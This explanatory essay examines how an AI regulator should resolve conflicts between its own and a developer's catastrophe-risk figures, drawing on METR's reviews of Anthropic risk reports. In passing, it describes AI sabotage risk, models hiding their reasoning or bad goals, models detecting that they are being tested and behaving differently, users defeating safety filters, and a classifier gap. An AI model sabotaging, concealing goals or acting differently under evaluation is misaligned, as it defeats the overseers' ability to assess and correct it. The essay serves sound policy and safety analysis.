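# What a regulator should do when its AI risk estimate differs from the developer's

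## What does it mean for the two risk figures to conflict?

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, assess before release whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe such as a biological attack or the disabling of a power grid. Public bodies in the European Union and California already oversee those assessments, and New York and Illinois will follow in January 2027. Either the developer or the regulator can state its conclusion as a risk figure, which is the probability it assigns to a defined harm occurring within a defined period, given a defined action such as releasing the model. A threshold is the risk figure above which the regulator refuses, restricts or stops the action. If the developer's figure is below the threshold and the regulator's is above it, the regulator has to decide what to do about the model before anyone can show whose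 figure is better.

The vocabulary of risk thresholds comes from older industries. US aviation guidance allows a probability of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) collected these examples to ask whether AI regulation could work the same way.

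### A probability with no record behind it

Aircraft fly enough hours for engineers to count failures and correct their risk estimates, but nobody can do that for an AI catastrophe. There are few past incidents, the harms are rare and very large, researchers have a poor understanding of why models fail, and there may be routes to harm that no one has thought of yet. Estimators therefore rely on modelling and expert judgement, which Koessler and colleagues regard as less reliable than incident data.

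Waiting does not help much either. Suppose one party puts the yearly risk of catastrophe from a released model at 1 in 100,000, another puts it at 5 in 10,000, and the model is then used for ten years without a catastrophe. Under the lower figure, the probability of that outcome was 99.99%, and under the higher one it was 99.5%, so the ten years favour the lower figure by a factor of about 1.005. It would take roughly 4,700 catastrophe-free years, added up over comparable models, to favour it by ten to one. Near misses and small-scale harms happen more often and provide more information, so Koessler and colleagues want regulators and companies to start collecting data on them.

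The two parties also hold different evidence. A developer knows what its model can do and how people use it, while a government has intelligence about how many malicious actors there are, what they are capable of and where society is vulnerable. Honest estimators will therefore often disagree, and small disagreements compound. One way to estimate the risk of a biological attack is to split it into five steps (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release) and multiply their probabilities. If two estimators differ by a factor of 2.2 at every step, always in the same direction, their final estimates differ by a factor of about fifty.

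### What a threshold adds

Koessler and colleagues give five reasons for setting risk thresholds. A risk threshold refers to the harm society cares about, while other triggers use a proxy such as computing power. It lets a regulator hold cyber risks and biological risks to the same level. It obliges someone to act on an estimate that might otherwise be ignored. It stops a company from waiting until it has seen its risk estimate and then deciding that level is acceptable. And it leaves the company free to choose its own safeguards, which matters while the technology is changing quickly.

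They weigh this against the unreliability of the estimates, which they consider the main limitation. They add that a general-purpose technology has so many effects that someone must specify which ones count, and that choosing an acceptable level of risk means putting values on lives and on future generations. They also worry about shading, where a developer reports a lower risk figure than the one it believes. Fixing a threshold in advance prevents later arguments about how much risk is acceptable, but it tempts the developer to lower its estimate instead. A regulator may then have to produce its own estimates alongside the developer's to check compliance.

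They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, which are predefined model abilities that trigger extra safeguards, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. Until risk estimates improve, risk thresholds should inform these decisions but not determine them. That seems right as far as it goes, but whoever picks the capability at which safeguards must start is still estimating how likely harm is at that point, whether or not they write the estimate down.

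### Conflicts that disappear on inspection

Two risk figures can differ without any disagreement about the world. The economist Jason Abaluck supplies a useful checklist. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, requires every forecast to fix five things, as precisely as a contract on a prediction market would:

- the conditioning event, including which safeguards are in place
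- the outcome and its severity
- the deadline
- the places and people covered
- the causal role the model must have played

A mismatch in time periods is the easiest to fix. A risk of 1 in 10,000 a year is about 1 in 120,000 a month and about 1 in 1,000 over ten years, so two parties who fully agree can give figures that differ by a factor of about 100. It is nearly as easy to fix a mismatch in the harms covered. US launch regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast, then replaced them with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three. An operator who compared only its blast figure with the combined limit would seem safer than it was. AI risk estimates can also use different baselines. For a harm that already exists, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues prefer to count only the increase that the model causes, but they note that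 nobody has settled whether the baseline includes AI systems already on the market.

Different assumptions about safeguards can produce a larger gap. Suppose the developer reached its figure of 1 in 100,000 by assuming that filters on dangerous biology questions will hold. The regulator accepts that figure if the filters hold, but thinks there is a 10% chance that users will defeat them, and that the risk would then be 1 in 200. Its overall figure is 0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.005, or about 5 in 10,000. That is about fifty times the developer's figure, and the whole difference may come from one disagreement about the filters, which testers can investigate by trying to defeat them.

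Scoring conventions have a similar effect. When OpenAI tested the capabilities of its model GPT-6 Astra, it counted a refusal as a success, on the view that the model could do the task but was unwilling. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) describes this as a choice about which error to prefer. An evaluator who counted refusals as failures would use the same transcripts to rate the model as less capable, and would probably arrive at a lower risk figure.

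The hardest mismatch to spot is when the two parties report different statistics. An estimator who is unsure of a risk can describe it by a spread of values and then report the median, the mean or a cautious upper bound. Suppose both parties accept the same spread, with a median of 1 in 100,000 and a 5% chance that the risk exceeds 5 in 10,000. If one reports the median and the other the upper bound, their figures differ by a factor of fifty even though they agree about the risk. If the spread is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, its mean is about 1.7 in 10,000, seventeen times the median. A decision that weighs expected losses should use the mean, because it is the overall chance of catastrophe after averaging over the uncertainty. A developer that quotes its median could therefore appear to meet a threshold of 1 in 10,000 when the mean of its own estimate exceeds it.

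The value that a risk has a 5% chance of exceeding is at most twenty times the mean, whatever the shape of the distribution. So if a developer reports a mean, a regulator reports this upper bound, and the regulator's figure is fifty times the developer's, the choice of statistic can't explain the whole gap. They also disagree about the risk itself.

### A conflict that remains

Suppose the parties have cleared all of this up, and the developer wants to release a model with an agreed set of safeguards. The developer and the regulator each estimate the probability that, in the year after release, a biological attack somewhere in the world will kill at least a million people and would not have happened without the model. Both figures are means. The threshold is 1 in 10,000 a year, the developer's figure is 1 in 100,000, and the regulator's is 5 in 10,000. These numbers are invented. The threshold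 matches the British nuclear limit, but that limit concerns the death of an individual near a plant and isn't necessarily the right one for an event that kills a million.

The two figures differ by a factor of fifty, and the gap matters because the threshold lies between them. Both figures would pass a threshold of 1 in 1,000 and fail a threshold of 1 in a million, so in either case the parties could leave their dispute unsettled. Conversely, figures of 0.9 and 1.1 in 10,000 are practically the same estimate but still lead to opposite decisions.

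Much therefore depends on where the threshold is set, and older industries offer little guidance. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report acceptable yearly probabilities ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Many regulators also use two thresholds. If the risk falls between them, the operator must keep reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. The developer's estimate of 1 in 100,000 falls between the British nuclear thresholds, so even if the estimate were correct, the developer would still have to look for further reductions.

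### The two errors and what they cost

A regulator facing this conflict can make a false clearance, by allowing an action whose true risk is above the threshold, or a false refusal, by blocking one whose true risk is below it. Because risk can't be observed directly, "true risk" here means the probability that all the obtainable evidence would support.

The threshold reflects a judgement about how the loss from a catastrophe compares with the benefit of the model. Let B be the net benefit of a year's use of the model, L the loss if the catastrophe happens, and p the risk. Allowing the release is worth B − pL and refusing it is worth nothing, so the regulator should allow it when p is less than B/L. A threshold of 1 in 10,000 therefore implies that L is 10,000 times B. If the catastrophe would kill a million people and the regulator counts each death as a $10 million loss, L is $10 trillion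 and the threshold implies that B is $1 billion.

| True yearly risk | Expected loss if allowed | Benefit if allowed | Better decision | Cost of the wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (developer's figure) | $0.1 billion | $1 billion | Allow | $0.9 billion (false refusal) |
| 5 in 10,000 (regulator's figure) | $5 billion | $1 billion | Refuse | $4 billion (false clearance) |

Suppose, for simplicity, that one of the two figures is exactly right, and let q be the probability that it is the regulator's. Allowing the release then has an expected cost of q × $4 billion, and refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − q) × $0.9 billion. Refusing has the lower expected cost whenever q exceeds 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 4), or about 18%. In general, the cut-off is the cost of wrongly refusing divided by the sum of the costs of wrongly refusing and wrongly allowing. On these numbers, a regulator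 should still refuse even if it thinks there is only a 25% chance that its own figure is right.

The cut-off is only as reliable as the cost estimates used to calculate it. If a year of the model were worth $3 billion, the threshold would move to 3 in 10,000. A false refusal would then cost $2.9 billion and a false clearance $2 billion, so the regulator would need to be 59% confident in its own figure before refusing. Forecasts of a new model's benefits could easily be wrong by that much.

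Expected loss may also be the wrong measure, since a regulator can reverse a refusal next year but cannot reverse a million deaths. Koessler and colleagues advise a margin of safety that grows with how severe and irreversible the harm is. Dutch nuclear regulators go further and make their limit a hundred times stricter for every tenfold rise in deaths, though expected deaths alone would justify making it only ten times stricter. Extended to a million deaths, their formula would require a yearly probability below one in a quadrillion, and it is hard to imagine an AI risk estimate that could show the risk was that low.

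### Who could be the regulator today

The European Union comes closest to the situation in the example. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Most of the detail is in a Code of Practice, which the Commission describes as a voluntary tool for showing compliance with the AI Act. Measure 3.4 of the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, available in an online copy from the Future of Life Institute, requires providers to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. The estimate "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative", so a provider can give either a range of percentages set against a range of euros or the single word "moderate".

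The Code handles thresholds much as Koessler and colleagues recommended. Providers define their own risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, may add risk estimates, apply a safety margin, and proceed only if they find the risk acceptable. The AI Office could therefore estimate a risk of 5 in 10,000 and have no figure from the provider to compare it with. Martino Lena objects that providers are justifying criteria they set for themselves.

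In the United States, states have acted first. California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The definition gives no probability for "material". Large developers must publish the capability thresholds they use and summaries of their assessments, and must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries about models they use internally. They must also follow the framework they publish, including its mitigations, but they write that framework themselves. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) therefore slightly overstates the gap when it says that a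 company that finds a substantial catastrophic risk has no duty to reduce it.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition and requires identical frameworks, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules. Illinois gives the role to its Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, under a definition that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls virtually identical. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit, but the auditor checks compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026) and does not produce a second risk figure. There is no comparable federal statute. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds risk assessment among the duties that recur across state and international rules, and the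 term there means identifying dangerous capabilities.

None of these regimes requires a developer to state a numerical probability of catastrophe. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives reasons why early rules might stay general: the risks are poorly understood, safety practices are immature, and regulators have limited expertise and access to information. For now, second opinions on a developer's risk assessment come mostly from outside evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports.

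### A proposal to give the regulator its own figure

Abaluck would change this by making outside forecasts the trigger for regulation. A government agency or its contractor would run a set of AI models as evaluators and give them read-only access to every frontier developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each evaluator would independently forecast the probability of specified disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if current plans went ahead. If a forecast exceeded the threshold, the regulator would step in, most naturally by pausing further frontier development, and the pause would end once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen and stayed down. The evaluators would run in sealed environments and release only their probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator. A developer that hid information from them could lose its authorisation to train or deploy models.

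Forecasts are appealing because they can change before a dangerous capability shows up in tests. It is less clear whether they should be trusted, and Abaluck wants the evaluators to first show that they can accurately predict events that happen often enough to score, such as release dates, benchmark results and minor security incidents. In the June 2026 comparison, the best language models did about as well as the median member of the public and worse than proven superforecasters, but they were improving.

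Success in forecasting frequent events would be useful but incomplete evidence that a forecaster can estimate a risk of 1 in 10,000. Abaluck measures accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. Two models in the data, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, differ by about 0.015 on this score. If the true risk were 5 in 10,000, a forecaster who gave 1 in 100,000 would score worse on that question than one who gave the true risk by an expected 0.00000024, which is about 60,000 times smaller than the gap between the two models. Brier scores could therefore rank forecasters well on ordinary questions without revealing a fiftyfold error in the estimated risk of a catastrophe.

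Abaluck also does not set an exact threshold for intervention. A risk of extinction above 10% within a year would call for immediate action, but Abaluck leaves lower risks for separate analysis. The regulator would step in based on the evaluators' estimate, and the proposal describes no way for a developer with a lower estimate to contest it.

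## What has happened when outsiders disputed an AI developer's figure?

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of risk reports by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The reviews record where a well-informed outsider disagreed with a developer and what happened as a result. But METR aims to inform the public about the risks of advanced AI; it isn't a regulator and can't refuse a release. Anthropic also gives its conclusions in words such as "very low", and neither side put a probability on catastrophe, so the reviews are only a partial guide for a regulator with a numerical threshold.

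### Two reviews that accepted the conclusion

In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage, in which a model acts against people's wishes on its own initiative and so contributes to a later catastrophe. They wrote the report as practice for duties that Anthropic's safety policy might later impose, and concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". They claimed that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks lasting more than tens of minutes, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

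For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft critique by its own stress-testing team, and internal evidence about the model's autonomy. METR asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions its judgement would depend on, then asked follow-up questions in writing and in interviews, including how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle. Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR found them small and reasonable, and Anthropic added some detail to the public version where METR thought readers needed it.

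METR graded its objections by whether they were likely to change the main conclusion. An earlier draft of its review contained 17 minor and 6 significant objections. The published review contained 9 minor objections, 3 significant ones and no critical ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. The main objection was that Opus 4 could in theory act on bad goals by something like instinct, without writing anything that revealed them. This possibility slightly lowered METR's confidence, but METR considered it unlikely in such a limited model and agreed that the risk was low.

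In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, again from an unredacted copy, and again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". Its main objection was to the tests Anthropic had used to look for misbehaviour. A model may detect that it is being tested, which METR (2026) calls evaluation awareness, and the results are then weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there might be more. It said it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new demonstration of its abilities.

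A regulator deciding before release would not have had those weeks of experience. A few uneventful weeks are better evidence about what a model can do than about the chance of such a rare disaster. Some of the model's many users would probably have discovered and shown off a striking new ability by then, but even ten years without a disaster would provide little direct evidence of how likely one is.

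### May 2026: the right answer for the wrong reasons

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field was very low. METR's reviewers, who had also seen non-public material, wrote in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had not adequately supported this conclusion.

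Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor, and it had found in earlier research that calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also found a gap in the argument, because AI could speed up research substantially, and so add to the danger, long before it automated research completely.

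METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own test results and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. It would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence Anthropic presented. The lack of reports is decent evidence about a model the public can use, but it would be weak evidence about one that only Anthropic's staff could use.

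METR and Anthropic therefore disagreed about the support for a conclusion they both believed. A regulator has to distinguish between a flaw in the support and an error in the conclusion. If it finds that the developer's figure of 1 in 100,000 rests on a bad survey, it loses one reason to believe that figure and has to rely on whatever else it knows, but it hasn't shown that the risk is 5 in 10,000. METR knew enough to agree with Anthropic anyway. A regulator that put the burden of proof on the developer, and considered only what the developer had submitted, could have read the same report and refused the release. So could a regulator that considered all the evidence but had to decide on release day, before METR's additional evidence existed.

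Because Anthropic planned to correct the report, METR published one review of the version it had received and another that covered the expected changes, and recommended that readers use the first. It had done the same in March. This is an improvement on 2025, when readers of the published review could see how many objections had gone away but not what most of them had been. Letting a developer fix mistakes is sensible, but a regulator also needs to know how often the developer makes them.

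### October 2026: a lighter review, with a veto

In its next report, published in August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings, the successor to the sabotage category, from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR had used those two labels almost interchangeably in its 2025 review, describing the risk as "low" in the summary and "very low" in the body. Once a developer treats them as separate levels, readers can't tell whether a reviewer who writes "low" agrees with a developer who wrote "very low".

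Verbal ratings are even harder to combine. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment as "very unlikely" and catastrophic harm from it as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Two readers could accept both ratings and still reach estimates that differ by a factor of twenty. One might take the ratings to mean a 5% chance of misalignment and a 60% chance of mitigation, which leaves a 2% chance of unmitigated misalignment. The other might take them to mean 0.5% and 80%, which leaves 0.1%.

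Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this part of the report for METR with less access than METR had been given before. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Such a review can test a report's reasoning but is unlikely to catch something the company itself has missed. Anthropic had missed something important elsewhere. According to ai.rud.is, it disclosed an eleven-month gap in its chemical and biological classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests, and revised that risk rating after the fact.

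Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after feedback from the company but kept its conclusions. Even an unused veto makes published reviews harder to interpret, because readers never see the ones a developer has blocked. If reviewers disagreed with developers 40% of the time and developers blocked half of the reviews that disagreed, readers would find disagreement in only 25% of published reviews. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), published five days before this review, Anthropic announced new terms that removed the veto. Those terms give METR's staff access similar to an employee's and let Anthropic require narrow redactions.

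### November 2026: less than two, or about two?

The next dispute was about a number. Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning for when AI greatly speeds up AI development. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress in its models' capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The cause must also plausibly be AI doing research, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

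This twofold speed-up is a rate of progress, so it can't be compared directly with a probability of catastrophe. Progress can be fast even when that probability is low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

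In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

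That criticism seems fair. The public wording matched Anthropic's best guess, so it wasn't false. But 1.97 is only 1.5% below the threshold, and nobody can measure the speed of research that precisely. Readers learned that Anthropic had put itself below the threshold, but not how close it was.

METR had meanwhile been making its own estimate. Its staff spent eleven weeks on the work, from August to October, and put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Brinsa and Bot Mutiny reported these figures:

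| Speed-up | Who gave it | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| "Not yet" 2 | Anthropic, in public (August) | How much faster AI makes its research |
| Just under 2 | Anthropic, in private | The same |
| 1.97 | METR, from Anthropic's private figures | One leading indicator |
| 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | METR | Growth in the index since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | METR | The same, under other choices of analysis |
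| 1.4 | METR | The same, with models from all developers included |
| About 2 (1.3 or 3 would be no surprise) | Most of METR's team | Overall judgement on well-specified tasks |

The 95% interval makes the index estimate look more certain than it is because, as Brinsa notes, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR also suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

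In one case, access to private data also moved outsiders towards a higher figure. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue for a single jump in capability with no lasting change in pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected much acceleration either.

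### Which side of the threshold?

Some of the apparent disagreement arose because Anthropic and METR made different comparisons. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's August statement compared research with and without AI assistance. METR compared the current rate of improvement with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, whatever the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone has multiplied the pace by about 1.8. Anthropic's "less than two" and METR's "about two" could then both be correct. METR's assessment also described October, while Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gives the August report's cut-off date as 15 July.

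The baseline matters just as much. Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much as the baseline, while METR used a nineteen-month average that may have included a slow stretch for Anthropic. If the fastest sustained rate was 20% higher than that average, a doubling by METR's measure would be only a 1.67-fold speed-up by the policy's measure.

The same developer could honestly report a speed-up of two, ten or twelve times, depending on what it chose to measure. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence, estimates how much faster researchers must be working if capabilities improve twice as fast as before. If computing power still grows at its old rate, improvements to algorithms must arrive about two to three times as fast. Those improvements depend on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments.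 If the two matter equally, the effective speed-up in labour is the square of that factor, or four to nine, and perhaps ten once the easy discoveries have run out. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelve.

Anthropic soon changed its position on the threshold. In a securities filing early in November, it said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment on 5 November, and Cotra wrote the next day that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

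Anthropic could change its position on the threshold without changing its August figure because its policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one. A dispute over the number can therefore continue after the dispute over the threshold has ended. Two parties could also agree on 1.97 and still argue about whether it is close enough to two to require action. METR's report may not have been the main reason for the change, because Anthropic made both statements in documents for its stock market listing, where a company can be held liable for misleading investors.

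### Reviewing and deciding

METR could stop at saying that a crossing was plausible, but a regulator would have had to treat the threshold as either crossed or not crossed. METR's overall judgement was a range of 1.3 to 3. The threshold of two is almost exactly in the middle of that range on a multiplicative scale, so the evidence does little to show whether it was crossed. The regulator would have to decide by comparing how bad each error would be. In the worked example, refusing the release was the better choice whenever the regulator's figure had more than about an 18% chance of being right. If the consequences were similar here, a roughly even chance that the threshold had been crossed would be more than enough reason to act. But the consequences of reacting too early or too late to a research speed-up are different, and someone would have to estimate them first.

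Anthropic wrote the threshold in its policy and also judged whether it had crossed it. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in overseeing the company, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote about the report that month. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests and cut non-public information from what METR published. Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

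The redactions were much heavier in 2026 than in 2025. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR said that it had been free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a reasonable concern when the evidence describes how to build better models faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Readers had to trust METR, which had disclosed that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. METR had also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

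Redaction would affect a regulator's own decision less than the public's ability to check it. METR saw the evidence that Anthropic removed, and a regulator with the same access could have acted on it without publishing it. The EU's AI Office, to which METR provides technical assistance, also has the legal power to demand documents that METR could only ask for. In the United States, the journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz backs the suggestion and thinks legislators should want to see METR's full report. However, METR also had eleven weeks of access to people who could explain what the numbers meant, which a regulator would not get by demanding documents.

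## Should the regulator act on the higher figure?

The simplest way to settle a conflict between two risk figures is to act on the larger one. In the worked example, the developer's figure is 1 in 100,000, the regulator's is 5 in 10,000 and the threshold is 1 in 10,000. Under this higher-figure rule, the regulator uses 5 in 10,000 and refuses the release. It would also refuse if the two figures were swapped. A release is cleared only if both figures are below the threshold, so either party can block it.

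The power to block a release adds little for a developer, which can already withhold a model it thinks is too dangerous. Its figure matters only if it asks to release a model while reporting a risk above the threshold. In most disputes, therefore, acting on the higher figure will mean acting on the regulator's.

The case for acting on the higher figure assumes that a catastrophe is irreversible, that wrongly clearing a system does more harm than wrongly refusing one, and that the higher of two conflicting figures is the safer guide.

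### Irreversibility

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* summarises the standard economic argument, which Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave in 1974. A decision-maker that is uncertain now, may learn more later, and has an option with irreversible results should give extra value to the options it can undo, such as refusing a release.

The extra value of waiting depends on the regulator learning something in the meantime. Waiting makes sense if testers spend the year trying to defeat the model's filters, and much less sense if nobody is collecting evidence. Refusing a release can also do permanent harm, for instance if the model would have sped up work on a medicine. Some releases are easier to undo than others. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but it can't get back copies that people have downloaded.

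If a catastrophe would be irreversible, that is a reason to count the loss from it as larger, and so to set a lower threshold, but it has no bearing on which estimate is more accurate. A regulator that has already lowered its threshold because the harm is irreversible, and then acts on the higher figure for the same reason, is counting irreversibility twice.

### The cost of each error

In the worked example, a false clearance costs $4 billion and a false refusal costs $0.9 billion. These costs depend on how far each figure is from the threshold. In the table, the regulator's figure varies while the developer's stays at 1 in 100,000, so a false refusal always costs $0.9 billion. As before, one of the two figures is assumed to be exactly right.

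| Regulator's figure | Cost of a false clearance | Confidence the regulator needs in its own figure before refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 in 10,000 | $0.1 billion | 90% |
| 2 in 10,000 | $1 billion | 47% |
| 5 in 10,000 | $4 billion | 18% |
| 50 in 10,000 | $49 billion | 2% |

Under the higher-figure rule, the regulator refuses in all four cases. Refusing is easy to defend in the last case, where even a small chance that the regulator's figure is right justifies it. In the first case, refusing is a mistake unless the regulator is at least 90% sure of its figure. The premise isn't true of every dispute, but it is true of the most extreme errors, since a false refusal can never cost more than the model's $1 billion benefit and a false clearance could cost thousands of times that.

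Another rule from decision theory, minimax regret, does take these costs into account. The regulator works out the most it could regret under each option and picks the option with the smaller amount. With the regulator's figure at 5 in 10,000, the most it could regret is $4 billion if it allows the release and $0.9 billion if it refuses, so it refuses. At 1.1 in 10,000, the amount for allowing the release falls to $0.1 billion, so it allows it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer this rule because it gives some weight to forgone benefits, while Sven Ove Hansson objects that precaution means avoiding the worst outcome. Hansson may be right about what "precaution" means, but a regulator still has to care about the benefits.

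### Is the higher figure the safer guide?

The best theoretical support for the third premise comes from Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*. They start from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, in which one urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls and another holds 100 black and red balls in an unknown mix. People can win $100 by betting on the colour of a ball, and they tend to prefer the first urn whichever colour they bet on. No single probability for the second urn can explain this, because if the probability of black is below one half, the probability of red must be above it. Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that people consider a set of probabilities for the second urn and judge each bet by its lowest expected value across the set.

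They proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms will choose as if using this criterion, so it is at least coherent. One axiom is uncertainty aversion: if two gambles are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. Another is that mixing each of two options with the same sure outcome, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better. In the worked example, releasing the model is worth $0.9 billion on the developer's figure and −$4 billion on the regulator's, while refusing is worth zero on both. The regulator compares the lowest value of each option, −$4 billion and zero, and refuses. The higher-figure rule gives the same answer as this criterion when the set consists of the two parties' figures and only a release carries a risk.

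The theorem doesn't settle whether those figures belong in the set. If the regulator admitted a third estimate of 1 in 10 from someone with no expertise, that estimate would determine its decision. Crès, Gilboa and Vieille (2010), in *Aggregation of Multiple Prior Opinions*, call it "a little extreme" to consider everything between the lowest and highest expert opinions. The range would be the same if nine experts said 0.4 and one said 0.1, or the reverse. The paper proposes that the decision-maker consider a range of weights for the experts and act on the worst result those weights produce.

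Suppose the regulator thinks its own figure deserves a weight of between 5% and 15%. The lowest expected value of releasing the model is then 0.15 × (−$4 billion) + 0.85 × $0.9 billion, or about $0.17 billion, so the regulator should allow the release. If the weight could be as high as 30%, the lowest expected value is about −$0.6 billion, and the regulator should refuse. A regulator can therefore be averse to uncertainty without always acting on the higher figure.

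### Maximin and its conditions

Maximin in its older form is much stricter, because the decision-maker compares the worst outcome of each option and ignores probabilities. A million deaths are possible at any risk above zero, so a regulator following maximin would refuse the release even if both parties put the risk at one in a billion. Arguments for maximin therefore support the higher-figure rule only by analogy.

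Even people who defend choosing the cautious option attach conditions. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) discusses three from the philosopher John Rawls: the probabilities are unknown or very uncertain, the chooser cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the rejected option could have an unacceptable outcome. Stephen Gardiner built a precautionary principle on these conditions and added that the threat must be realistic.

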